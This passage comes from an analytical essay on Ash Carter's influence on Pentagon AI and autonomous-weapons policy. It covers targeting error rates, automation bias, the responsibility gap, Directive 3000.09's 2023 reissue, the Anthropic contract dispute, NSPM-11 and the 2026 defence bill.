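- Total flagged: 59, of which about 16% are hostile

Five out of six flagged vehicles are harmless, because harmless vehicles outnumber hostile ones by 99 to 1. The same figures would suit an advertiser, because 16% of the people who saw the advert would be likely buyers, instead of 1%, and the mistakes would only briefly irritate about 50 people. An air force that struck every flagged vehicle would hit about 50 that posed no threat. For even half of the flagged vehicles to be hostile, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1%.

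A second check helps a lot if it is independent. If an analyst reviews the 59 flagged vehicles with the same error rates as the software, but makes mistakes unrelated to the software's, about 9 hostile and 2.5 harmless vehicles would stay on the list.

### When the analyst trusts the software

That calculation assumes the analyst really looks. If the analyst accepts the software's answer half the time, about 26 harmless vehicles stay on the list instead of 2.5. Crootof calls the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions "automation bias", and notes that it affects even people whose job is to correct the machine. Her example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The ship's combat system had labelled the airliner with the icon of a fighter jet, and the crew fired despite data that contradicted the label. According to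 O'Connor, later investigations blamed overwhelmed personnel, so stress also played a part.

Maven makes the problem more pressing because it cuts hours or days of planning to minutes. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, warned in Albergotti's report of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each target.

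It is still unclear how far deference to AI contributed to the deaths at Minab. Some reports cite over-reliance on AI, while Albergotti's sources blame people working from stale information and think AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, because the software is one part of a larger targeting system. The same objection applies to Carter's essay. He would have engineers audit the algorithm and the data before use, but he did not discuss how a reviewer's attention might change after the software has been right 200 times in a row. Testers would need to measure the error rate of the software and its users together, at the speed of a real campaign.

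### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had been working on Carter's press-conference problem for almost two decades. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the manufacturer or operator of a learning machine cannot fairly be held responsible for what it does, as they traditionally would be, because they cannot predict its behavior even in principle. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap in responsibility. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what would normally be a war crime. He concluded that neither the designers, the commander nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible. Since he believed someone must be responsible for killing in war, he argued that using these weapons would be wrong.

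Carter agreed with Matthias that nobody can follow the machine's reasoning, but argued that blame doesn't require anyone to predict the particular error. A drug regulator cannot say which patient will react badly, but it knows the rate from trials and is responsible for judging that rate acceptable. Similarly, someone who fields software known to flag 5% of harmless vehicles has chosen to accept those mistakes. This argument is persuasive as long as the tests resemble the conditions of use, but it is weaker in war, because the enemy changes those conditions on purpose.

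Sparrow's problem is harder for Carter. If a tragic outcome is defensible whenever people took care, then in those cases nobody is to blame, which is the gap that Sparrow described. Carter could reply that every war has accidents for which nobody is to blame. But he would then need to distinguish being to blame for a death from having to answer for it, which he never did. A Secretary who had done everything right would deserve no punishment, and "It's not our fault" might be true. But it would still be the wrong thing to say, because the Secretary would owe the families an explanation, compensation and a serious effort to prevent the next death.

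Other philosophers have tried to close the gap through military rank. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argued that the chain of command can determine who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. Carter's scene seems to call for something close to this, and soldiers sometimes take responsibility unprompted. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls ordering his Ranger platoon to fire during a battle in Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, snipers and machine-gunners all pointed to the same conclusion. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that it was "my decision and my responsibility",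 although the order was probably defensible by Carter's test.

No senior official has done the same for Minab. More than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had yet to accept the blame directly, and in late November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably a common human error, not new technology. Another official said the failures went back years and involved multiple layers, according to Egypt Independent. Carter had anticipated an official who blamed the software, but officials can avoid responsibility just as well by spreading the blame across many unnamed people.

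Carter's remedy of documentation and multiple checkers could make this worse. If a dozen qualified checkers each document a share of the work, each can truthfully say that their own part was in order. Documentation assigns responsibility only if it shows who decided to go ahead and what that person knew. At Minab, a good record would show who dismissed the alerts and who set a pace that made dismissing them seem reasonable. Carter did not ask for a named person to answer for the result. The directive's senior review does link named officials to a weapon, but it does not cover software that only recommends targets to people.

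The opposite danger is that one junior person takes all the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how blame for an automated system's failure falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over it. Carter's approach gives operators some protection because it directs attention to designers, auditors and buyers. He also thought it unreasonable to blame the final user unless someone could show negligence, although negligence is easiest to show against the analyst who clicked past a warning.

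The law of war requires commanders to take feasible precautions in every attack, however carefully engineers designed and audited the software years before. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) concludes that the Minab strike almost certainly violated that duty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as evidence of the same failure.

### New puzzles and military costs

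Carter wrote that the press sometimes alleges that AI has created new kinds of ethical quandary, but that "no such cases have been found to date". He would count a case only if neither expert scrutiny of the technology nor existing moral principles could resolve it. He did not mention the responsibility gap, which was an obvious candidate. He might fairly have said that the gap long predates AI. As Crootof explains, if nobody acts wilfully then nobody is criminally liable for deaths in war, and neither international nor domestic law gives the victims of accidents a remedy. But the problem's age does not mean it has been solved, and Carter wrote as though familiar principles already supplied the answer.

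Carter set artificial general intelligence aside in an endnote because he considered its definition imprecise and its arrival date elusive, and he joked that human immortality might come first. This omission does no harm for software that labels vehicles, but it matters more as the software takes on planning. Albergotti reports that Palantir, the company behind Maven, expects language models to become more important in military operations, and that they could one day suggest strategies or even make targeting decisions. Testers can count a classifier's false alarms, but it is much less clear what would count as an error rate for a strategy.

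Finally, Carter claimed that the United States would lose nothing to less scrupulous opponents, because good engineering "can accommodate both high performance and good ethics". He offered no evidence, but some exists. According to Crootof, experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could explain both the higher success and the lower harm. Still, a missile that hits a school by mistake has missed its intended target, so accuracy serves both performance and ethics.

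Using AI does not by itself produce that accuracy. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined the early use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Checking also takes time, and a few minutes of review could be fatal when there is an incoming missile. Frank Kendall's worry about the side that decides faster therefore applies to reviews as much as to decisions to fire.

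The compound at Minab, by contrast, was a fixed site, probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. By July the American commander in the region was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Since the military was going to run out of targets anyway, it could have taken the time to check this one.

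## Carter's influence on later Pentagon AI ethics policy

Carter died in October 2022, three months before the Pentagon reissued his directive with its central standard intact. The surviving wording is the clearest sign of his influence, although Scharre's group drafted it. Another sign is that an institution he founded wrote the first version of the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. There is little evidence that later officials credited him with their ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* says he issued the 2012 policy, and Breaking Defense says he signed it, but his signature shows only that he had the authority to approve it, not that its ideas were his.

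### The Board's five principles

The Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board for AI ethics principles in 2018, soon after the Google employees' protest over Project Maven. The protest is the likeliest prompt, because the department wanted commercial AI and had just learned that the people who build it might refuse. The Board published its proposal in October 2019, and Mark Esper, then Defense Secretary, adopted a revised version in February 2020. The Department of Defense later copied the five principles into the directive:

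- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
- Reliable: each AI capability has well-defined uses, and engineers test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
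- Governable: engineers design AI so that it can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and so that the department can shut down a system that misbehaves.

The principle on responsibility borrows "appropriate levels" and "judgment" from the 2012 directive, but it governs people's conduct, whereas the directive's standard governs the design of weapons. The principle also covers all of the department's AI, including software such as Maven that only recommends targets. Its use of the word "responsible" brings it closer to the question in Carter's 2022 essay of who answers for a wrongful death.

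The Board's proposal would have made people responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon left out "outcomes". Under the Pentagon's version, an official could therefore accept responsibility for deploying a system properly without accepting responsibility for what it did. Neither version requires the department to name the person responsible for a particular system.

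Carter had been out of office for more than two and a half years when the Board published its proposal. He had contributed by creating the Board, a panel of technologists that the Pentagon could consult. That mattered, but the department could have asked other advisers, such as the Defense Science Board. On traceability, the Pentagon may even have influenced Carter. His 2022 advice to audit an AI system's data closely resembles a principle that the Pentagon had adopted two years earlier, though both could simply reflect good engineering practice.

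The Pentagon has had trouble getting the people who build weapons to apply the principles. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported on an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. The office that took charge of responsible AI in 2022 had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. Officials told the same auditors that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The audited projects included systems for recognising targets and seeing through camouflage, where a mistake could kill someone.

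Carter's other institutions have been more useful for adopting technology than for restraining it. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. Owen West took leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, Carter's Silicon Valley office, to run the project that is setting it up. The command is to rapidly build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", according to a memo obtained in December by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Carter had wanted the unit to speed up adoption, so this is part of his legacy, but it shows his influence on procurement rather than ethics.

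### What the 2023 reissue kept and changed

Kathleen Hicks, who held Carter's old job of Deputy Secretary, approved the new version of the directive on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who led the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change". The department said it updated the directive because of new technology, changes in the department's structure and a changed security environment (ASDNews, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, as Breaking Defense reported, mostly through clarifications, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review and a working group to help with the reviews.

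| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Central standard | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The same words |
| Senior reviewers | The Under Secretaries for policy and for buying weapons, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The Under Secretary for policy and the Vice Chairman at both stages, joined by the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before fielding |
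| Limits on each attack | Time | Time, area and other operating conditions |
| A gun defending an unmanned ship | Needs senior review | Exempt if an operator supervises it and it targets only equipment |
| A drone that loses its radio link | Must not choose new targets | No separate rule, but a drone designed to choose its own targets needs senior review unless another exemption applies |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot remove the legal review | Omits that exception, though a separate paragraph still requires a legal review |
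| AI principles | None | Weapons that use AI must comply with all five |

Horowitz's description is fair, because the standard and the two-stage review both survived. The definition of an autonomous weapon now refers to an "operator" rather than the "human operator" of the 2012 text, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted when it came out. This change is less alarming than it looks, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

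Some of the clarifications make the policy stricter. The glossary now specifies that a general class of targets, such as a particular model of tank, does not count as a "specific target group". An operator who tells a missile to find any tank of that model has therefore not selected a target, and the missile is not semi-autonomous. This narrows the loophole for homing missiles that ICRAC's article identified, but does not close it, because the rule still relies on the procedures users follow.

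Other changes loosen the policy. The new exemption for unmanned vehicles and vessels isn't limited to defense against fast or numerous attacks, as the exemption for manned ships still is, although saving a crew was the best reason for letting a machine fire first. The new version also drops the prohibition that applied when a drone lost its radio link. This may change little in practice, since a drone with a mode for choosing its own targets would now count as autonomous, but officials can now decide whether to allow what the old rule prohibited.

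Human Rights Watch found the reissue inadequate because it sets procedures for weapons that the organisation wanted a treaty to prohibit. Horowitz did not really dispute that the directive allows such weapons, telling reporters, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system." They disagree about whether internal procedures are enough, which depends a good deal on whether the Pentagon uses them.

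### The missing record of senior reviews

In 2019, when the directive was almost seven years old, the Pentagon said it had not yet required any weapon to undergo senior review. In October 2023 a reporter asked again whether officials had assessed any autonomous weapons, and the department would not answer, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The question had become more pressing because Hicks had just launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said its systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons.

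An empty record could mean that programme managers did not propose such weapons because they wanted to avoid a review, in which case Carter's procedure worked. It could also mean that managers designed or labelled their weapons to fit the exemptions, or that the technology was not ready. These explanations have very different implications for his legacy, but the public evidence is not enough to distinguish between them. The 2023 directive requires the department to document each decision that a weapon is exempt. If the department kept those documents and gave an auditor access, the auditor could check whether managers had stretched the categories.

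### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and to make AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. The order also implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its earlier restraints, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive is an internal policy, so a use of force can violate it and still be lawful. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore cannot hold the Pentagon to the directive, let alone to a former Secretary's promise.

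Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial large language model cleared for classified networks, refused contract changes that removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. The administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and moved to cancel its federal contracts, and the company challenged the action in two lawsuits. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* traces the dispute to February, when the company questioned the reported use of Claude in planning operations against Venezuela and Iran.

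Anthropic's limit on weapons was stricter than the directive, which permits fully autonomous weapons once senior officials approve them. That limit was closer to what Carter publicly promised in 2016. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If that were true, Anthropic's condition would not have required the military to give up anything.

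The official was wrong about the directive, much as Carter had been when he said it ruled out autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's better argument is that elected governments and their officers should decide how to fight, and a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. Someone who accepts that argument can still want a rule on autonomous weapons, but the rule has to come from the government.

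Carter argued that engineers can guide the military's use of AI by taking part. The dispute counts against extending that argument to contractors. Anthropic took part and tried to secure its influence in a contract instead of relying on goodwill, and the department treated the attempt as a reason to find other suppliers. Engineers inside the government may still have the influence Carter described.

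### NSPM-11 and the rewrite of the directive

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the new policy. It allows waivers of up to a year for ending contracts. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that there was "absolutely no question" that this came from the Anthropic dispute.

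The memorandum refers to an "unbroken chain of command", makes commanders and agency heads answerable for meeting obligations on free speech, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties, and requires AI that people can monitor and correct. But it does not mention human judgment over the use of force. It calls only for the military to adopt AI carefully under the new directive, and for the systems to "respect the chain of command". A directive could meet those terms whether or not it kept the 2012 standard.

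Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, saw "a lot more continuity here than change" and noted that the department had already announced an update. Shanahan thought three months was enough for modest revisions but not for a sweeping overhaul, and warned that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more worried. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the rewrite shortened testing or limited human judgment. DefenseScoop covered the letter in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), and NOTUS reported that he was still waiting for a reply the following week.

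Outside experts wanted changes to the Pentagon's definitions. Tan (2026) argued in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating them because people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* went further and proposed treating the whole kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring targeting software, including the kind used in the Iran campaign, under the directive.

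The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and it is unclear whether Hegseth met the deadline. The department does not seem to have announced a new directive by early December, although it could have issued one without publicising it. The 2023 version is therefore the latest one whose treatment of human judgment the public can examine.

### The 2026 defence bill

Congress could make the standard harder to remove. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) lists the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill as reported on 15 June. That version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar AI from deciding whether to use a nuclear weapon, and bar the military from using AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving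 autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its safety testing.

The bill would write the 2012 language into law, so a later Secretary could not delete it without Congress. It would also extend that language to the planning of attacks, which the directive's rules for weapons do not cover. But as NOTUS pointed out, the bill does not explain what level of judgment is appropriate. Courts and inspectors would have to apply a phrase that the Pentagon has left undefined since 2012. An attack planner who spends 20 seconds on each target could claim to meet the standard, and a critic would find little in the text to dispute that claim.

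The bill had not become law by early December. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed a bill, but the Senate's version was still the committee text (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits.

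The same Senate bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a Senate Armed Services Committee summary. If legislation does not arrive, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo Vincent obtained. Officials can therefore begin to expand autonomous warfare without a new law, but the proposed limit on AI planning has no legal force until Congress passes it.

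### Why the wording lasted

Carter's signature partly explains why the policy has stayed consistent for fourteen years, but it is probably not the main reason. The people who drafted the policy deserve more credit for its wording. Scharre's group chose the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Horowitz's team kept it when they could have replaced it. Horowitz told NOTUS that the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies. A different Deputy Secretary might well have signed the same text in 2012, although Carter's interest in the subject must have helped to get it through.

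The law of war binds commanders whatever weapon they use, so it would have kept some human responsibility in place even without Carter and the drafters. That explains why no Pentagon leader has proposed handing responsibility to software. Carter and the drafters deserve credit for what the law does not explain, which is the particular wording of Directive 3000.09 and its requirement that three senior officials approve a weapon twice.

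Engineers' protests came too late to explain the 2012 directive, but they probably explain why the Pentagon wanted broader principles in 2018. Engineers' power is limited because the department can go to another supplier, as Anthropic's experience showed. Carter built the panel that wrote the principles, but the Google employees may still have done more than he did to extend the idea of human responsibility from weapons to the rest of the military's AI.

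Carter's successors made the final decisions. The first Trump administration left the standard unchanged in 2017 and adopted the AI principles in 2020, and the Biden administration combined the two in 2023. Keeping the standard constrained them little because it prohibits no particular weapon and lets officials decide what is appropriate. A stricter rule, such as Carter's public pledge taken literally, would have forced each new Secretary to obey or repeal it. NSPM-11 does not require Hegseth to keep the phrase, so if it appears in a rewritten directive, that would be stronger evidence of its appeal than its survival in 2023, when officials were trying to change as little as possible.
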